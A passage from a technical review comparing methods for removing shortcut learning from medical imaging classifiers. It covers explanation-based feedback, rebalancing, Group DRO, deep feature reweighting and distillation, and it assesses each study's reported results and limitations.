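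The physicians rated the program an average of 5.67 out of 7 for reducing errors on rare labels, and the engineers rated it 4.83. Several physicians said the heatmaps had moved towards the right place. Two engineers said the performance figures had hardly changed, which they attributed to the small number of marks. Physicians who judge a correction by its heatmaps may therefore be satisfied with a network that diagnoses no better than before.

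Shi and colleagues illustrate the change in the heatmaps with examples but do not measure it. They use "bias" to mean errors on conditions that are rare or often occur together. No image contained a known shortcut, so the study cannot show whether physicians would find and remove one. They also did not test the networks at another hospital or compare how rough and careful outlines affect accuracy.

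### Whether the order of mistakes matters

In an interactive loop, the program selects which images a person sees first. If those images give a false impression of the model, the person's later feedback might be worse. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it.

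The researchers tested this with 713 people recruited online, who were not clinicians. Each participant saw blurred photographs with a box that the researchers had placed themselves but presented as a classifier's attempt to find a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each. For everyone, 60% of the boxes they saw were in the right place, but one group saw most of the errors in the first half, another in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. The participants' own boxes covered an average of 76%, 76% and 75% of the face, respectively. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two rounds and were told between rounds that the model had been updated. The supposed model's performance in the first round varied by group, but the second round was the same for all. Average coverage in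 the second round was 78% in every group.

Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness hardly differed between groups either. They ranged from 3.06 to 3.13 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 3.34 to 3.43 in the second. The clearest effect of order was small. On difficult images with a misplaced box, the boxes left by people who had seen many early errors overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

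Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order is not a serious obstacle, and their samples were large enough to support this for similar tasks. Image difficulty mattered much more. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face in easy images but 62% in difficult ones. They also did worse when the model's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), so their feedback was worse when a correction was needed.

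Deciding what counts as evidence of disease takes more judgement than recognising a face, which anyone can do. The study also had no network to retrain, so it could not test whether boxes of this quality would correct one. Incomplete masks worked in the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, but they were at least in the right place.

### "Ignore this" or "look here"

A person can mark the features a network should ignore or the ones it should use. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared these two kinds of feedback on image classification. Marking the shortcuts a model relied on led to higher accuracy and better explanations than marking valid features.

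This agrees with the benchmark's results on decoy clothing, where rewarding attention to the shirt did not reduce the grey square's influence. But "ignore this" is harder feedback for a clinician to give than "look here", because it requires recognising the shortcut rather than just knowing where the disease is. MEDebiaser uses the easier kind, which may be one reason its performance on the ear images changed so little.

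The same team also tried to reduce the work to choosing one good and one bad heatmap. A program made the choice in the version described earlier, but in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023), the researchers chose the two examples by eye. Their COVID-19 collection has a shortcut that is easy to overlook. All its images of viral pneumonia come from children aged one to five, whose upper arm bones still have visible growth zones at the shoulder. A network can therefore identify viral pneumonia from signs of the patient's age.

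The good example was a heatmap concentrated on the lungs and chest, and the bad one highlighted the shoulders and background. After retraining, the share of the brightest pixels inside the lungs rose from 32% to 35%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. About two thirds of those pixels were still outside the lungs, so the two examples had conveyed little of what the researchers wanted. Better heatmaps might not have solved the problem, since a child's lungs also differ in size and shape from an adult's. Hagos and colleagues recommend that future studies involve clinicians in judging both the diagnoses and the explanations.

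### What a mask that is too large teaches

Radiologists often mark a finding with a rectangle because it is quick to draw. The rectangle also contains healthy tissue, and the effect of including that tissue depends on the loss function.

A clinician's annotation that is larger than the lesion can train the network to respond to healthy tissue. Suppose a radiologist's box covers 100 cells of a heatmap's grid and the lesion fills 40 of them. Some methods use a Dice loss, which divides twice the overlap by the combined size of heatmap and box, then subtracts the result from 1. A heatmap that covers exactly the lesion has a loss of 1 − (2 × 40)/(40 + 100) = 0.43. One that fills the whole box has a loss of zero, so training pushes the network to respond to the 60 healthy cells too. The mean squared difference in MEDebiaser has the same effect if the physician's polygon is too large.

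*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) avoids this by penalising only the share of the heatmap's strong part that lies outside the box. In the example, both heatmaps have a penalty of zero, so the network can concentrate on the lesion. The method also keeps a separate set of boxes for each disease. If a patient has an enlarged heart and a lung nodule, a single combined mask would reward the network for basing the nodule diagnosis on the heart.

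Four networks were trained on chest X-rays from a Vietnamese collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 types of abnormality. The table shows results without the penalty and with it at full strength. Mean average precision is the average precision for each abnormality, averaged over all 14.

| Network | Share of heatmap inside the correct boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
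| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The heatmaps changed far more than the diagnoses. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once and tested it on images from the same collection, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. They measured the heatmaps with the same method they used in training, and caution that better alignment is not direct evidence of what the network relies on.

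The researchers also took their boxes from the dataset instead of from clinicians responding to heatmaps. Where several radiologists had marked the same finding, the researchers merged all the boxes, so disagreement made the permitted region larger.

When a mask of irrelevant regions is too large, it also covers real evidence beside the shortcut and discourages the network from using that evidence.

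### Shortcuts that clinicians cannot see

Some shortcuts leave nothing for a clinician to mark. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays from PadChest after blacking out either the lungs alone or the whole rectangle around them, which also hides the heart.

Even with the rectangle covered, the networks reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 and 0.72. The rest of the picture therefore contained information about the diagnosis beyond these three facts. Networks trained on complete images also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, cut out along their outline.

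A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at images with the same areas hidden and found two of the 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart, still visible because only the lungs were covered. The resident was the only reader, did not know the direction of the beam, and found some complete images difficult too. Still, the networks did so much better that they must have used signs a radiologist would not normally look for.

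Attribution maps explained only some of this. In one image, the map highlighted a pacemaker, which a radiologist could easily mark. In others, it highlighted the edges, where nothing visible could account for the network's answer. A clinician could still mark the edges as irrelevant without understanding them, as Viviano and colleagues did with their circular mask. But this would not work for noise that a scanner adds to the whole image. Sourget and colleagues point out that a map of a single image may not reveal such noise.

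Their second task, detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina, shows how a clinician could approve a faulty network. When the researchers hid the optic disc, the AUC fell to 0.58 or lower, which suggests that the networks had used the right structure. But doctors compare the size of the cup at the disc's centre with the size of the whole disc, and the disc's size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

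They then took a network that saw only the disc and slightly enlarged the visible area in the images with glaucoma. The AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. Enlarging the area also reveals tissue around the disc, so this does not precisely measure the effect of disc size. It does show that the network responded strongly to the size of the visible area. A heatmap would have highlighted the optic disc, and an ophthalmologist would have had no reason to correct it.

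### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

A clinician can see a tag or a stripe in an image without suspecting that a network uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal this. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on pictures of dogs, and paired one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

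Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the heatmap methods, even when the researchers knew it was there. The researchers also imitated a user who does not suspect a tag and looks only at images without one. The heatmaps for these images showed no clear sign of a problem. They differed somewhat from those of a sound network, but a hospital has no sound network for comparison, and images without a tag cannot show that tags are the problem.

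The heatmaps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag for networks that did not use it. A clinician who trusted such a heatmap would correct a fault that did not exist and might make a sound network worse.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median rating of a classifier that used a shortcut.

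| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less confident in the faulty classifier, but only the group given both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure of detection and is more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some kinds of explanation may reveal unknown shortcuts.

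For a clinician, the safest use of an explanation is to check a specific suspicion, which a search that groups similar explanations may suggest.

### Using a language model as the critic

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, replace the marking of individual images with a written description of each diagnosis. Their method has five steps:

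1. An expert describes in a few words how to recognise each class.
2. Software makes an attribution map for each selected image and divides the image into regions around the areas that most increased the network's score.
3. A vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, compares each region with the description and judges whether it is relevant.
4. A second prompt turns this judgement into a yes or no, and the rejected regions become the mask.
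5. The developer retrains the network with the RRR penalty.

To limit the work involved, the researchers used only the images on which the network was most confident, because they expected shortcuts to produce confident answers. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the images selected this way contained the planted tag, compared with 25% of images chosen at random.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as the critic. The table compares it with two other models on the knee X-rays. The gains in worst-group accuracy are averages over seven training runs, with standard deviations.

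| Critic | Rejected regions that contained the tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 |

Recognising an obvious tag was no longer a problem for GPT-5, released in 2025, but the middle column counts only wrong rejections, not tags that the critic missed. GPT-4o-mini still produced a nine-point gain, even though most of the regions it rejected contained no tag. Many of those regions may have been background that was harmless to reject, or some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

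Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science to check the results. These reviewers agreed with the critic's choice of regions in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they found the later heatmaps closer to what they expected. They were familiar with medical imaging, but the study does not describe them as clinicians, so their agreement is weak evidence that the medical judgements were right.

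The critic mostly supplied everyday knowledge, such as that a letter at the edge of an X-ray is not part of a knee. It could not judge which part of the knee showed arthritis, and the researchers did not intend it to. On skin photographs, it rejected everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had described. This removes unknown shortcuts in the background, but it would also remove a valid sign in the surrounding skin if the expert's description left it out. Some experts recognise disease by intuition and may struggle to write a complete description.

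The resulting masks, like others, also cannot separate a shortcut from evidence in the same place, even with a better critic.

### Guidance that needs no marks

Shu and colleagues use a loss term that penalises similar attention maps for different diseases. It needs no feedback, and adding experts' outlines to it did not raise the AUC.

The term is zero when the maps highlight separate areas. This encourages the network to find specific evidence for each disease, but that evidence may not be valid. For example, a network that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain and an enlarged heart by the pacemaker would receive no penalty, because its two maps would not overlap. Shu and colleagues warn that guidance without human input may encourage shortcuts. The term can also penalise correct maps, because fluid around the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue often appear in the same place.

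The experts' outlines are meant to prevent such errors. With both terms, the network found 69.7% of the cases of atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), up from 63.8% without either. In a presentation of the work, Shu and colleagues estimate that this could mean detecting atelectasis in more than 15,900 additional patients each year in the United States. They extrapolate from 553 test images to 530,000 operations and assume that 60% of the patients develop the condition. They don't account for false alarms, which may also have increased.

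The combined method has not yet reduced radiologists' work. Every training image came from a collection with expert outlines, and Shu and colleagues did not test how many of those outlines they could have left out.

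## Does explanation-based correction beat simpler remedies when data are scarce?

The physicians who tested MEDebiaser needed more than 20 seconds to outline a region in an image. Noting whether an X-ray shows a chest drain is quicker, and hospital records often already contain the patient's sex, the department and the make of scanner. A network can use any of those three as a shortcut, but nobody can outline them in an image. The best argument for skipping explanations is that if developers can label a shortcut, they can use the labels to change what the network trains on, without checking which parts of the image it uses.

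The simplest remedy is rebalancing. In the worked example with tags, two groups of 490 patients had a tag that matched the diagnosis, and two groups of 10 had a tag that did not. Showing each image from the small groups 49 times makes all four groups equal. A classifier that reads only the tag is then right about 980 of 1,960 images (50%), while one that reads the lungs is right about 90% of them, so training favours reading the lungs. But each small group still contains only ten different patients, and a network may memorise them instead of learning to read lungs.

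### Rebalancing with larger datasets

Müller and Berens tested rebalancing on chest X-rays and retinal scans. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The retinal task was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that removed some of the image's fine detail. In both training sets, 95% of the images followed the shortcut. They consider this realistic, citing a COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source.

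They compared rebalancing with disentanglement, which divides the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the shortcut. The loss is:

loss = classification loss for disease and shortcut + λ × dependence between the two parts

One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate during training. The table shows the AUC in per cent, first on test images where shortcut and disease were unrelated, then on images where their correlation was reversed. The last column gives the training time in minutes, first for X-rays, then for retinal scans.

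| Method | X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 / 46 | 92 / 74 | 6 / 5 |
| Rebalancing | 88 / 84 | 96 / 90 | 2 / 6 |
| Distance correlation | 79 / 49 | 95 / 88 | 14 / 11 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 / 85 | 99 / 98 | 3 / 10 |
| Mutual information | 88 / 85 | 97 / 97 | 52 / 76 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement and took two minutes. Adding distance correlation gained one more point, which is less than the variation between training runs. It helped more on the retinal scans, where the AUC under the reversed correlation rose from 90% to 98% and became much more stable.

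Rebalancing did not remove the shortcut from the network. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the representation for 67% of X-rays, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. The remaining information about sex did little harm in this test, but it might matter in another population.

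Müller and Berens did not test any explanation-based method, and they drew their training sets from collections of 100,014 X-rays and 59,756 retinal scans. Their results strongly support rebalancing when the rare combinations of disease and shortcut include many different patients, but a hospital with only a handful of such patients has a harder problem.

### Group DRO and deep feature reweighting

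Two better-known methods also use group labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss over all patients with:

loss = the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose a tag reader has an average loss of 0.05 in each large group of the worked example and 3 in each small one. Its average loss over all 1,000 patients is 0.11. Ordinary training therefore favors it over a lung reader with a loss of 0.3 in every group. Group DRO uses the loss in the worst group, which is 3 for the tag reader and 0.3 for the lung reader, so it favors the lung reader.

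Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the usual version trains on all the groups but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It can also give small groups further priority by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392.

Group DRO stops working if the network memorises the small groups. The training loss on those groups then falls to almost zero, so the method has almost no training error to correct, even though the network still misclassifies new patients from the same groups. Developers try to prevent this by heavily penalising large weights and stopping training early.

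Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using a dataset with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the signs of disease and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Retraining one layer takes little time and few images, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset. With four groups and only eight images in the smallest, the balanced dataset can have at most 32 images.

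### A comparison with eight images in the rare groups

Delzer and Bender compared both methods with three that use explanations. P-ClArC projects out the shortcut's concept direction, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction, and counterfactual knowledge distillation retrains the network on altered images. They used the same five datasets as the 2025 comparison by Bender and colleagues. Two of the datasets are medical. The shortcut is the hospital's colour cast in the Camelyon slides and size in the ovarian follicle dataset.

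Every dataset except the follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the two-sided version of Camelyon, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. This left two rare groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the one-sided version, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals but 98% of the cancer images came from one, which left one rare group of the same size. The follicle dataset was too small to resample, so it was used unchanged. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

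The Camelyon test set had 1,700 images in each of the four groups. The table shows average accuracy over the groups, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The methods that need shortcut labels received the true ones.

| Method | Camelyon, two-sided | Camelyon, one-sided | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3 / 9.2 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 63.2 / 23.0 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
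| Group DRO | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better, and that counterfactual distillation was the most consistent. It had the highest average accuracy in six of their nine tests, but five of those used synthetic squares or photographs of faces. In the three medical tests, RR-ClArC, DFR and counterfactual distillation each came first once.

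Across the medical tests, the five methods have similar mean average accuracy, from 75.9% for DFR to 79.3% for counterfactual distillation. They differ much more in worst-group accuracy, where Group DRO has the highest mean (65.4%) and counterfactual distillation the lowest (49.6%). On these results, a hospital most concerned about patients for whom the shortcut misleads the classifier would have no reason to prefer counterfactual distillation, the more elaborate method.

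Counterfactual distillation lowered worst-group accuracy on the one-sided slides from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not tell why from looking at the altered slides, because judging whether such a slide still shows cancer takes a pathologist. On the same slides, RR-ClArC helped the worst group but slightly lowered average accuracy.

### How fair the comparison was

The test put the simpler methods at a disadvantage. Developers normally run DFR on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had no spare images, so they reused training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them, DFR came within 1.2 points of the best method. Group DRO also started from a network that had already learned the shortcut,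 whereas developers usually apply it from the beginning of training.

Counterfactual distillation again had an advantage that a hospital would lack, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data rather than a human expert. Bender also helped devise the method, and both researchers worked on the 2025 paper that presented it as the best method tested.

The study is not an independent replication of that paper either, since most of the figures for Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual distillation are identical in the two publications. The DFR figures changed, falling from 71.9% to 63.2% on the two-sided slides and rising from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles. These changes of about nine points are larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

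The follicle results are also imprecise because the test set had only about 150 images. DFR's lead in the worst group, 70.8% against 66.7%, is consistent with a difference of one image, 17 correct out of 24 against 16.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

The case for simpler remedies depends on someone being able to label the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels inferred by SpRAy, software that groups images with similar explanations. In these tests, even Group DRO and DFR depended on explanations for their group labels.

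SpRAy produced no usable labels for the two-sided slides because it grouped them by a black bar instead of the colour cast. The bar appeared on some images from one hospital, all of them healthy. It may have been a second shortcut, but labels for it do not help correct the colour shortcut. The next table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, for the other two medical tests.

| Method | Camelyon, one-sided | Follicles |
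|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 77.5 / 57.5 | 76.1 / 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 / 38.6 | 73.5 / 59.3 |
| P-ClArC | 76.5 / 32.2 | 78.3 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 75.8 / 34.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |
| Counterfactual distillation (uses no labels) | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

On the slides, every method except DFR lowered accuracy for the worst group compared with no correction. Average accuracy rose slightly for three of those four methods, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed the harm. On the follicles, RR-ClArC lowered both average and worst-group accuracy.

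The follicle results are the best evidence for counterfactual distillation, which needs no group labels and beat the next-best method by 5.6 points. But it still needs a teacher that can judge every altered image, and in this test the teacher was the network trained on balanced data.

A hospital would probably get worse labels than Delzer and Bender did. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the explanations. They already knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce the result.

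### Choosing a model with two validation images

Most corrections require developers to choose settings, such as the penalty's weight, the layer to correct and when to stop training. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the network that does best on validation images. If the shortcut also works on those images, selecting by ordinary accuracy favours a network that uses it. The uncorrected network for the two-sided slides correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images but 55.3% of the balanced test images. A network that recognised cancer with 90% accuracy at both hospitals would have scored nine points lower in validation.

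Delzer and Bender instead chose most of their corrected networks by average accuracy over the four groups, which gives the rare groups the same weight as the common ones. But accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so each of those images moves the four-group average by 12.5 points. In the two-sided version, an image from a common group moves the average by about 0.26 points, so one rare image counts as much as 49 common ones.

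With only two validation images of rare patients, a developer can easily discard a good network and keep a poor one by chance. A network that classifies half of all rare patients correctly has a 25% chance of getting both images right. If the developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A much better network, which classifies 80% of rare patients correctly, gets at least one of the two wrong 36% of the time. Real candidates make similar errors, which lowers the 99.7%, but trying more settings raises it.

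The error shrinks slowly as the number of images grows. For a network with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with two images and 4 percentage points with 100.

Several settings chosen on validation data were poor choices. On the follicles, the version of P-ClArC selected this way took its concept direction from a classifier's weights and scored 76.6% in the test. The same settings with the covariance direction would have scored 81.1%, moving P-ClArC from last to third among the five methods. Each follicle group had more than two validation images, so having slightly more validation images per group does not solve the problem.

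RR-ClArC was affected most, because small changes in its settings could alter the result drastically. The researchers searched penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 million, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. On the smiling faces, the network they selected using inferred labels scored 57.0%, compared with 68.7% for the one they selected using true labels. The candidate ranked twelfth in validation with inferred labels would have done about as well as the true-label network. The correction had therefore worked despite the faulty labels, but the validation images did not identify the network in which it worked. On the follicles with inferred labels, choosing among the top 20 candidates by validation score was no better than choosing at random.

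This problem affects simpler methods less because they have fewer settings to choose. DFR added no settings beyond those of ordinary training, and the researchers tried five strengths of the weight penalty for Group DRO. The options they list for P-ClArC give 156 combinations, and RR-ClArC has more. This practical advantage of the simpler methods does not appear in the accuracy tables.

Counterfactual distillation also doesn't need validation images with group labels to decide when to stop, because it uses the teacher's judgements instead. Those judgements must not rely on the shortcut.

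The methods also differ in running time. DFR needed a few passes through its small balanced set, and P-ClArC usually finished in one or two minutes. Group DRO needed hundreds of passes, sometimes more than a thousand, but never took more than two hours. Counterfactual distillation took the longest, so the researchers could not search its settings as thoroughly as those of the other explanation-based methods.

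### Adjusting the output instead of the network

Kina and Petersen propose a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. They reason that an ordinarily trained network learns how common the disease is among patients with and without the shortcut, and builds this into its probabilities. In their chest X-rays, it therefore overestimates the risk of a collapsed lung for patients with a drain and underestimates it for those without one.

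The remedy is to adjust each group's probabilities as if the disease were equally common in both. Taking 50% as the common rate, the adjustment is:

new odds = old odds × (1 − π)/π

Here π is the share of the group that had the disease in the training data. The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. Suppose π is 75% for patients with a drain and 25% for those without. For a patient with a drain and a predicted probability of 0.6, the correction lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.33. For a patient without a drain and a predicted probability of 0.4, it raises the odds from 0.67 to 2, which is a probability of 0.67. The correction therefore reverses which patient is ranked as more likely to be ill. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation images.

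The table shows the AUC first on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, then on images where only one was present. MedSigLIP is a medical foundation model, and only its final layers were fine-tuned.

| Network | No correction | DFR | Adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.806 / 0.452 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 / 0.568 | 0.731 / 0.630 | 0.757 / 0.874 |

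The adjustment did better than DFR for both networks on images where the shortcut is misleading, and it requires no retraining. On a second X-ray collection, this simpler method also outperformed an earlier one that steers the network towards the diseased area using boxes drawn around it, the kind of annotation that explanation penalties use.

The method greatly reduces performance on the images where drain and disease go together. Someone also has to record whether each new patient has a drain so that the software can apply the right curve. The researchers' own drain detector had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 images.

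A more serious limit of the method itself is that, if each curve rises steadily, it cannot change the order of two patients who both have a drain, or of two who both lack one. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, the network would rank everyone as before. The method removes the unfair comparison between the groups, but it doesn't make the network better at recognising a collapsed lung within either group.

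Kina and Petersen also had far more evidence for choosing their settings. Their main validation set had 577 images, and in about a quarter of them the drain pointed to the wrong diagnosis. They chose the settings that maximised the harmonic mean of the two AUCs, which is low if either AUC is low. For the uncorrected DenseNet-121, the harmonic mean is 0.37 and the ordinary mean is 0.61.

### Learning from a small clean dataset

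A hospital may be able to assemble a few hundred images without the shortcut even if it cannot label its whole archive. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, train a "specialist teacher" on such images and use it to guide a second network, the student, which trains on the remaining, biased images. The student's loss is:

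loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions

The method compares the student's predictions with the teacher's at several layers as well as at the output. Small classifiers attached to these layers predict the diagnosis from what the network has computed so far. If the student uses a shortcut in an early layer, its predictions there become confident long before the teacher's do, and the added term penalises this. Comparing only the final outputs worked much worse.

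Boland and colleagues planted shortcuts in 2,914 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a collapsed lung. The shortcut was either faint noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position. They trained the teacher model on 20% of the images, without the shortcut.

Group DRO barely helped in this setting. When the correlation between the fixed square and the disease was 95%, the share of diseased patients that the uncorrected network detected differed by 91 percentage points between images that followed the shortcut and those that contradicted it. The gap was 98 points with Group DRO and 9 with the specialist teacher. However, the researchers did not tune Group DRO for their data, and it did reduce the gap for randomly positioned squares at 75% correlation.

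The comparison also gives the teacher nearly 600 clean images, which Group DRO lacks. In a parallel experiment on skin photographs, a teacher trained on only 56 clean images still substantially reduced the student's bias. But the images need to be clean. On the X-rays, performance had already dropped noticeably when 5% of the diseased patients in the teacher's training data had the noise or the fixed square. Boland and colleagues advise developers to focus on removing the most obvious shortcuts, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

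### Tests at other hospitals

Boland and colleagues also tested their networks, without retraining, on 1,000 X-rays from MIMIC, a collection from a different institution. The planted shortcut had matched the disease perfectly during training but was absent from these images. CutMix, a simpler remedy that needs no labels for the shortcut, replaces parts of each training image with parts of others. The table shows the AUC.

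| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary, with shortcut | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| CutMix, with shortcut | 0.526 | 0.692 | 0.724 |
| Specialist teacher, with shortcut | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

The student networks did about as well at the other institution as a network trained without the shortcut, so the correction carried over to a new hospital. This is encouraging for planted artefacts, but it does not show whether the method would remove a natural shortcut that both institutions share, such as a chest drain.

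Delzer and Bender's comparison did not test explanation-based methods on images from a new source. Their Camelyon test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, only in different proportions. The results therefore show whether a network stays accurate when a known correlation disappears, but not whether it stays accurate on slides stained at a third hospital. Pahde and colleagues and Bareeva and colleagues also tested on images from the collections they had trained on.

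Cooke and colleagues, who used edited X-rays, and Kittisut and colleagues, who used gaze guidance, tested their networks on outside data, where the gains were mostly smaller than at the training hospital. All of these tests used stored images, and none of the studies tracked a corrected network in use with patients.
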